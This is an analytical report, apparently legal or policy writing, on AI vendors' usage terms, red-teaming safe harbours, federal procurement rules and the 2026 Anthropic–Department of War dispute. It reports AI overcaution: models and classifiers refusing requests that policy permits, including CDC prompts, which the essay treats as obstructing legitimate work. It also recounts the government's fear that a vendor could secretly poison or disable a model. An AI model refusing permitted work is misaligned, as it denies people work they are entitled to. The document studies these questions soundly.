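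Testing a model's safeguards requires attacking them to find flaws, which is called red teaming, and AI companies' terms generally prohibit this. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

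They also describe effects that are harder to count. Some researchers choose milder attacks or safer topics, and others share their findings only with friends. They report a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helps an applicant get into its research programmes. Much of this comes from informal conversations among researchers who had decided to do such work, and the authors acknowledge that the sample omits those the terms deterred altogether. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but a weak basis for estimating its size.

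Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy, and would waive the terms that forbid the testing. In a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid damaging systems and report flaws promptly, and would usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

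Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection. Under the paper's proposal, protection therefore depends on conduct that a court can examine afterwards, and someone who never reports a flaw or who breaks the law does not qualify. This works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards anyway. It works less well for protecting accounts, because a person who has extracted instructions for making a pathogen still has them after losing the protection. The paper therefore also suggests that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would reduce the risk, but it might still exclude independent testers without an institution.

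Some vendors acted quickly. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Anthropic began paying rewards for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that worked broadly in high-risk fields such as biological weapons. Cohere allowed stress testing of its service but made no explicit legal promise. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) had also warned that legal risks might still deter researchers despite the existing safe harbours.

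In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action against the researchers and support them if someone else sues. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects its own network of outside testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks people who find security flaws to coordinate with it on timing, but states that it supports their right to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a promise not to retaliate against researchers who find vulnerabilities. A developer could make this promise by contract without waiting for legislation.

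Outside testing has grown anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a variety of external testers. But OpenAI's policy still prohibits unsolicited safety testing, much as Network Associates required its consent for reviews. OpenAI has a far better reason for wanting control, since a published jailbreak can help people do harm and a poor firewall review cannot. That reason justifies a delay before publication and some vetting of testers, but not letting the vendor alone decide who may look for its mistakes.

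### Terms that change and refusals that nobody published

Raysman, Brown and Crowell concluded from the Network Associates ruling that vendors should keep their documents consistent. They suggested that vendors could do this by including a clause that lets them amend the licence with or without notice. A customer who accepts such a clause knows that the terms may change but not how.

Under the EU Directive, a seller may reserve the right to change an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. That rule is sensible for someone who pays for a chatbot by the month. The Directive doesn't cover businesses, and its rule would be less help to one whose product depends on the model. For example, a firm that started reselling access to Meta's API in August 2026 could easily read the next month's rule requiring written permission, but it already had customers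 by then. A fair vendor would give such a firm time to adapt, unless the change responded to an urgent danger.

Loosening a policy can disappoint people too. Someone who chose OpenAI before January 2024 because it banned military uses had no say when it dropped the ban. They could cancel, but they could not get back the money they had already paid.

Customers can read a vaguely worded term and still not know what it covers. Longpre and colleagues quote Midjourney's threat to recover its costs from customers who knowingly infringe someone else's intellectual property, which is followed by the warning "We might also do other stuff". They think this deters research on copyright. The wording is aimed at infringers, but an artist who prompts the generator to produce a recognisable film still, to prove that it can, might wonder whether the threat applies. Vagueness is worse when the vendor also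 makes the final decision about what the term means. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since nobody can list every method of fraud in advance. Examples would help, as would a way for customers to ask beforehand whether a use is allowed. If the vendor has offered neither, doubts about the term should be resolved in the customer's favour.

AI products also have restrictions that appear in no document. A model may refuse a request that the usage policy allows because training has made it overcautious or a classifier wrongly flagged the wording. Longpre and colleagues point out that an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it, or the user interface cut off the answer. The next version of the model may also behave differently under the same policy. A nurse asking about lethal doses could read every published term and still not know whether the model will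 answer.

Vendors cannot predict every refusal, so demanding a complete list would be unreasonable. But when a safeguard intervenes, they can tell the customer that it has and which rule it serves, and provide a way to report mistakes. Anthropic took a step in that direction in June 2026, when it promised to announce certain refusals and downgrades.

### Public opinion

Several organisations polled Americans in 2026 on whether AI companies may limit how the government uses their products. One poll, which Morning Consult conducted on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, surveyed 1,976 adults. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% thought that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how customers use their products, even when the government disagrees.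 The margin was narrower on a more specific question, with 53% in favour of letting AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% in favour of requiring them to give the military full access. Among Republicans, support fell from 65% on the general question to 43% on the specific one (ITIF, 2026).

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless, and 23% chose a compromise between the two. In a March poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, reported in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% of voters said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations.

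Support for the limits themselves seems broader. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports a survey of 2,200 adults that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned that month. The questions differed, so wording may explain part of the gap between the polls, but some people probably want limits and would rather Congress set them. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in US phone-app downloads for the first time in early March (Newsday, 2026). Some of the people who downloaded it were siding with Anthropic, and others may have just heard of Claude for the first time.

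In these figures, more voters accept a company's limits on military use than reject them, though the margin depends on the question and far fewer Republicans agree. This bears on the objection that such a company is defying the voters, but it doesn't make a restriction fair, since majorities can approve of unfair terms.

### Three restrictions compared

The table applies the six conditions to Network Associates' ban on reviews, OpenAI's ban on using its models to train substitutes for them, and Anthropic's refusal to let the Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

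| Condition | Review ban | Ban on training substitutes | Anthropic's two exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alternative | Doubtful: rivals used similar terms | Yes: several capable models allow it | Partly: other suppliers, but none yet on classified systems |
| Connected reason | Weak: a notice was enough | Mixed: safety and commercial rivalry | Strong for weapons; a moral reason for surveillance |
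| Clear scope | Clear ban, misleading about its source | Mostly, though "substitute" is arguable | Clearer for weapons than for "mass" surveillance |
| Stability | Poor: new wording, but old copies stayed on sale | Moderate: OpenAI can revise its policy | Good: the department sought the change |
| Enforcement and appeal | Poor: the vendor decided alone | Moderate: customers can appeal to OpenAI | Uncertain in borderline cases |
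| Third parties | Other buyers lose information | Less competition, perhaps some added safety | Protects people outside the contract, may hinder some lawful operations |

The review ban would be unfair even if every customer had read it before paying. OpenAI's ban is a tolerable commercial term for a customer who can train on another company's model instead, but it would be much harder to defend if all the good models had the same ban. That has not happened, because Meta and DeepSeek have released models without one.

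Anthropic's exclusions are strongest in their reasons and their protection of third parties. They are weaker on alternatives, given Claude's place on classified systems. But Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the department was negotiating with four leading laboratories at once and asking all of them to allow every lawful purpose.

The exclusions are most open to criticism on enforcement. Anthropic says it never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner". If that is accurate, the company applied its rules consistently, but it is still unclear who would decide whether a new intelligence programme counted as mass surveillance, and how quickly. If both sides had agreed on a procedure and a decision-maker for such cases, they would have resolved a reasonable part of the department's complaint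 without removing either exclusion.

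## May a government buyer insist on any lawful use?

The Department of War wanted Anthropic to remove both exclusions, not to find a better way to settle borderline cases, because by early 2026 it had a general policy of buying AI only on terms that allow every lawful use. It would not be odd for a bank to adopt the same policy, but federal agencies must follow purchasing rules under which they normally accept the licence a vendor offers everyone else.

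### How federal agencies buy software

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchases by US agencies, and a defence supplement (DFARS) adds rules for the military. The rewritten part on commercial products (*FAR Overhaul*) requires agencies to buy commercial software under the licences vendors customarily give the public, if those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Officials generally may not require a vendor to grant the government wider rights to use the software unless both sides agree.

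The Department of Defense's version, in *DoD RFO Deviation Part 27*, is nearly the same. If the customary licence is too narrow, the buyer negotiates with the vendor, and the contract lists each additional right the vendor grants. An agency can therefore turn down a licence that does not meet its needs, but it cannot expand its rights without the vendor's agreement.

An overhaul of the FAR that began in 2025 changed some of the numbers that lawyers use for these rules.

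| Rule | Former number | Current number |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies take the vendor's customary licence | FAR 12.212 | FAR 12.107 |
| Licence terms that create unauthorised spending obligations do not bind the government | FAR 52.212-4(u) | FAR 52.212-4(s) |
| Military buyers take the customary licence and negotiate for anything more | DFARS 227.7202 | DFARS 227.7202, with revised text |

Both sets of numbers are still in use. Agencies apply the new text through deviations, which are authorised departures from the official regulation. The Department of War's deviation, *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12*, took effect on 1 February 2026. The official text still had the old number in March, as *12.212 Computer software* shows. The first proposed rules for making the overhaul permanent appeared on 23 June, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026).

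Some common licence terms conflict with federal law. Many end-user licences require the customer to indemnify the vendor, which means covering its losses if, for example, someone sues it over what the customer did. An official who accepted an open-ended indemnity could commit money that Congress had never appropriated, which the Anti-Deficiency Act prohibits. The older text, *12.216 Unenforceability of unauthorized obligations*, makes such clauses unenforceable against the government. The problem became pressing when agencies wanted to use social media sites, and it was addressed by a 2013 interim rule, available on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. The protection now applies automatically, even when an employee makes a small purchase with a government purchase card.

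A ban on surveillance creates no such debt, so it does not break this rule, but enforcing the ban is harder. According to another federal notice on GovInfo, some licences let the vendor terminate the contract if it believes the government has broken the terms. The Contract Disputes Act has its own procedure for such disputes, and the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with its work until they are resolved. An AI vendor's quickest remedy against an ordinary customer is to close the account, but a vendor that did this to a federal agency might itself be in breach. Vendors therefore have a reason to prefer technical restrictions when they sell to the government.

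### The policy on paper

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy. In it, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

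Hegseth presented this as a new understanding of responsible AI. In a 12 January speech quoted by LexBlog, he defined it as truthful AI "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". By that definition, any secure and legal use is responsible, whether or not the vendor's terms allow it. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough" also "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the extent to which a model does what people intend.

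The order is hard to square with the department's own purchasing rules. Under the DFARS text revised in February, officials still may not make a vendor give up rights in commercial software without mutual agreement. No standard clause governs the government's rights in such software, yet a standard any-lawful-use clause seems to do just that. The subtitle of Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* calls the department's strategies for acquiring rights in AI systems "conflicted". The department has a respectable answer: it needs the freedom to carry out lawful missions, a licence without that freedom doesn't meet its needs, and a vendor who signs has agreed. That answer works as long as a vendor can refuse and lose only the sale. Whether rules about software licences cover a model that stays on the vendor's servers is also debatable, since the department is arguably buying a service.

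President Trump went further in June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on. Unlike an any-lawful-use clause, which defines what the customer may do, the order addresses the vendor's ability to interfere. A company that hosts its own model can nearly always switch it off or tighten a filter. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, even where the company is only a subcontractor. They may grant waivers of up to a year.

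The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing contracts for much of the civilian government, tried something similar and then retreated. Its draft clause of 6 March would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, points out that the draft left that phrase undefined. Another provision, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), said that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause would also have overridden the vendor's commercial licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

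Contractors objected strongly, and on 17 June GSA published a revised proposal without the any-lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government's licence would now cover only the contract's purposes, and only those features needed for them that the vendor already sells commercially. This moved GSA back towards ordinary commercial terms on permitted uses, although Trump moved the national security agencies further from such terms the same month. The proposal, which was open for comment until 3 August, still requires contractors to ensure that models are truthful and free of "ideological dogma", and Pullin and her colleagues warn that a vendor's content policies could cause problems under that requirement.

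### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on 27 February, the day the department broke with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It also lists three red lines, which bar the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions such as those in a social credit system.

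The published contract language is narrower than the red lines. It prohibits using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control over a particular weapon, this clause doesn't prohibit the models from directing it. The wording on high-stakes decisions is conditional in the same way.

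OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its limits would still apply if the government later relaxed those laws and policies. The published text only partly supports this. Its requirement for testing before deployment cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, but its sentence about human control gives no date. This soon mattered in practice, because in June Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question in OpenAI's favour.

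The surveillance terms improved after the first announcement. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added term under which the department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also accepted that this term covers deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data, the practice that worried Amodei. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still exclude information about Americans that the department comes across while looking for something else. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

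This addition makes the dispute look less like a clash of principles. Amodei complained that the government can lawfully buy such data. If that is right, the department accepted a vendor's limit on a lawful use in a contract that starts by allowing every lawful use. The department could answer that it conceded nothing, since OpenAI reports that the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. But then it would have lost little by giving Anthropic a similar assurance.

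OpenAI relies more on technical restrictions. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps full discretion over their safeguards, and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Its engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI criticises other laboratories for loosening their safeguards in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. The criticism has merit because it is hard for a vendor to cut off a federal agency. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but a classifier works even while the two sides dispute whether the government did.

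The technical limits also have gaps. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. A drone that has lost its data link would need one, but a connected weapon could in principle take instructions from a remote model. Much military AI is also not fully autonomous. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that armed forces already use AI to generate targets and support decisions in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. She adds that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has troubled American allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures.

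Other companies accepted similar terms. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said xAI had agreed to the same conditions as OpenAI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He described contracts that cite existing legal authorities and include safety mechanisms both sides accept, and called this the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that in May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for AI on classified networks. The agreements cover "lawful operational purposes". Some of these companies mainly sell chips or hosting, but the department clearly had more choice than when Claude was the only model on those networks.

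### The case for the clause

In his June memorandum, Trump describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out missions. Superiors can discipline a commander who breaks the law, and Congress can investigate. Thayer objected that a usage policy gives someone outside this chain a say in military work. In a February post quoted by TechNet, Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

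Another argument for a single standard is practical. If the military used several suppliers, each with its own exclusions, it would have to keep track of which model was behind each tool and what that model's vendor prohibited. Stallman raised this objection to ethical licences for free software, and it is stronger for an officer who has minutes to decide. Military lawyers already advise on what the law allows, but they would need a good deal of guesswork to advise on what a vendor means by a word like "mass".

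Reliability is the most urgent concern. Suppose analysts are searching intercepted messages for a planned attack, and the model stops because some of the senders are Americans and a filter mistakes the work for domestic surveillance. The analysts' lawyers may have approved the search based on classified facts the vendor has never seen. A generally sensible limit can be wrong in that case, and the analysts may have no time to appeal.

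Vendors can answer each of these points. The Constitution settles who commands the armed forces, but it does not oblige a company to sell them every service it could provide. Under the government's own regulations, a vendor may grant or withhold wider rights in commercial software, so withholding them is hardly defying the state. The argument for one standard is stronger, but clear definitions would answer much of it, and large organisations routinely manage software with differing licences.

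The clause also does less for reliability than its supporters suggest, because a model can still refuse a use that the contract permits. OpenAI's contract permits every lawful use but leaves OpenAI in charge of filters that could block the analysts' search, just as Anthropic's might. A buyer worried about mistaken refusals could demand tested performance, a fast way to override errors, and advance notice before any cut-off, and could keep a second supplier ready. Hegseth's strategy requires systems built so that the military can replace components quickly.

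The department can fairly reply that replacing a model in the middle of an operation is very different from replacing it in peacetime. That is a strong reason to forbid sudden cut-offs, but a weaker one to forbid exclusions that both sides wrote down before the work began, because the military can plan around those.

### The case against the clause

An "any lawful use" term protects people only as far as the law does. Rosen finds significant gaps in the law on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Updating such directives also usually takes too long to keep up with the technology. Where no rule covers a use, "lawful" may mean only that legislators have not yet considered what the new models can do. The government's own lawyers also judge first what is lawful, and the courts may never review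 that judgement, as in Stallman's torture cases.

Defenders of the clause reply that Congress should fill these gaps. They argue that a company that fills them by contract is making policy in private, and that its competitors may make different policy soon afterwards. Rosen criticises the government but shares part of this concern. She notes that OpenAI and the department negotiated their safeguards in a hurry, in private and without congressional oversight, and that the full contract is not public.

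This is a good reason to want legislation, but it doesn't follow that vendors should drop their limits in the meantime. A vendor's refusal covers one product and ends with the contract, and Congress remains free to regulate the same conduct. The reply would be stronger if every capable vendor adopted the same exclusion, because then a lawful programme might have no supplier.

Vendors also know how their models fail. Hegseth is willing to accept imperfect alignment, and a department that puts speed first will sometimes use a model in ways its maker thinks premature, so vendors may not want to leave the decision to the buyer. The department can answer that it does not take models on trust. Trump's memorandum requires testing and evaluation, and OpenAI's contract requires rigorous testing before any use in autonomous systems. The military can also test a model on classified data and in battlefield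 conditions that the vendor cannot reproduce.

The vendor and the department each know things the other doesn't, so a restriction tied to evidence might suit both. The contract could exclude fully autonomous weapons until the model passes tests that both have agreed on. According to Swenson, Amodei's refusal applied "at least at the current time", which suggests there was room for this. Such a term would not help with surveillance, because the objection there gets stronger as the model performs better.

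The last argument is that a seller may decline work. The department can accept this and reply that it publishes its terms as openly as any software company does, and that a vendor who dislikes them can sell elsewhere. The any-lawful-use clause is in effect a standard-form contract written by the buyer, and the usual doubts about such contracts apply to it, particularly when one customer is very large or all customers use the same term.

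GSA's first draft shows how far such a term can reach. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, under a click-through agreement the seller cannot negotiate. The seller would have had to certify that the model maker complied with the whole clause, though it could neither change the model maker's policy nor safely promise that the policy would not matter. Sorting veterans' paperwork involves no chain of command, and GSA was right to drop the language. The case for insisting on any lawful use is much stronger in combat and intelligence work, where delay can kill people and commanders answer for the result.

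Even there, the policy is a position for negotiating new contracts. Rosen notes that the administration had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a contract in July 2025. Hegseth adopted his policy six months later. A buyer that changes its mind can ask the vendor to amend the contract. If the vendor refuses, the FAR lets an agency terminate the contract for the government's convenience, without accusing the vendor of fault, and negotiate a settlement. The agency can then invite bids from companies willing to accept its new terms.

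## What happened between Anthropic and the Department of War?

In February and March 2026, the Department of War declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, though it could have ended its dealings with the company in the ordinary way and moved to another supplier. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits made public much of what is known about the negotiations.

The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin decided the case without a trial, on facts that neither side seriously contested. Many of these facts are undisputed only because the government did not rebut sworn statements by Anthropic's own staff. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on 25 September, gives an account more favourable to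 the department.

### Before the dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War used it in connection with military operations, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the department had access to Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

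The terms for this work were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of fully autonomous weapons.

The department did not treat these two limits as a security problem at the time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the department and GSA approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work. In July the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The department's files contain no mention of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

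### How the two limits worked

Anthropic's safeguards monitor the commercial Claude and can sometimes intervene during use. In Claude Gov's weaker version, a monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block requests or change answers, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit", banned mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see the department's prompts, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance.

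Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To make any change, Anthropic must train a new model. Cloud providers and the department then test it on prompts that imitate real work, and the department decides whether to install it. The government produced no evidence against any of this.

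The D.C. Circuit paid more attention to training. It stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", for example to stop it from helping make biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written constitution whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. The court said such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

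Both accounts can be accurate, since one is about the contract and the other is about the model. Claude might refuse work that the contract allows, but so might OpenAI's models. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and later told the department that the problem was "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC attributed the problem to malice or carelessness, or was unhappy with the solution. The incident is fair evidence that Anthropic's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national security customers.

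### From private drafts to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December until 4 March, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

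Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This concern about reliability made the objection to surveillance partly technical, though Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. In an email of 15 January, Amodei said the proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

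Meanwhile, the argument was becoming public. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include any-lawful-use language in its AI contracts. That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he spoke about the subject to *The New York Times*. Press reports relied on unnamed sources and quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in their emails.

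Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government does not dispute. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or compromised.

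He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, whereas the designation would have meant treating it as a threat.

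Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he objected that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

### The orders of 27 February

President Trump posted his response on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its people "Leftwing nut jobs", and said their selfishness was putting American lives at risk. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Department of War, would have six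 months to phase it out. He said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later, accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He wrote that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He insisted on "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose.

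In his post, Hegseth also directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The company was to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service". He ended the post by saying the decision was final.

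Read literally, the ban on commercial activity applied to far more than military work. A firm that sells boots to the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. The ban would also have included Google and Amazon Web Services, which both supply the department. Each owns at least 10% of Anthropic, according to the disclosure statement in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. But he never withdrew it, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it.

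### The formal determinations and the Michael memorandum

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations against Anthropic under two statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), a defence law, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (section 4713), a procurement law from 2018. Both let the government exclude suppliers that endanger sensitive systems. The determinations were narrower than the posts. The designation under section 3252, for example, barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor in purchases for national security systems, but it did not forbid a boot-maker from using Claude.

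Anthropic received notice on 4 March and sued on 9 March. Anthropic says it did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until 19 March. In the meantime, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into contracts with the defence industry.

The only analysis supporting the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei. He dated it 2 March, the first business day after the posts. The file also contained a report on Anthropic that an outside vendor had prepared by 26 February, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the department cited.

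Michael described a risk that grew during what began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". In his account, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He wrote that Anthropic then used the negotiations for publicity and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that its leaders finally questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during the fighting if it thought someone had crossed its red lines.

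| Claim in the memorandum | Evidence for it | How far the sides agree |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | None in the department's file | Anthropic's staff denied it under oath, and the government stopped relying on it |
| A new version could hide flaws or biases | AI models are hard to inspect | The government conceded that this applies to other vendors' models too |
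| Anthropic wanted an approval role | Michael's account of a meeting | One side's description |
| Anthropic questioned a military operation | Michael's account and press reports | The sides disagree about what the question meant |
| Anthropic aired the dispute in public | An essay, an interview and a statement | Undisputed, though Hegseth also spoke publicly |

The government's case changed most on the first claim. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his statement a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a new version to misbehave.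 A vendor could in principle do that, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to, and it did not show that the department's own tests would miss it.

Michael based his claim of an "approval role" on a meeting of 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. Lin described this as an offer to relax the policy, because without exceptions the two bans would have been absolute. An officer might see it differently, since having to call a company for permission during an operation is an approval role in any ordinary sense, at least for the two prohibited uses. The memorandum implied a wider role, but nothing else in the record supports that.

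The episode involving a military operation is harder to reconstruct. Michael said an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the contractor as Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January (summary of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

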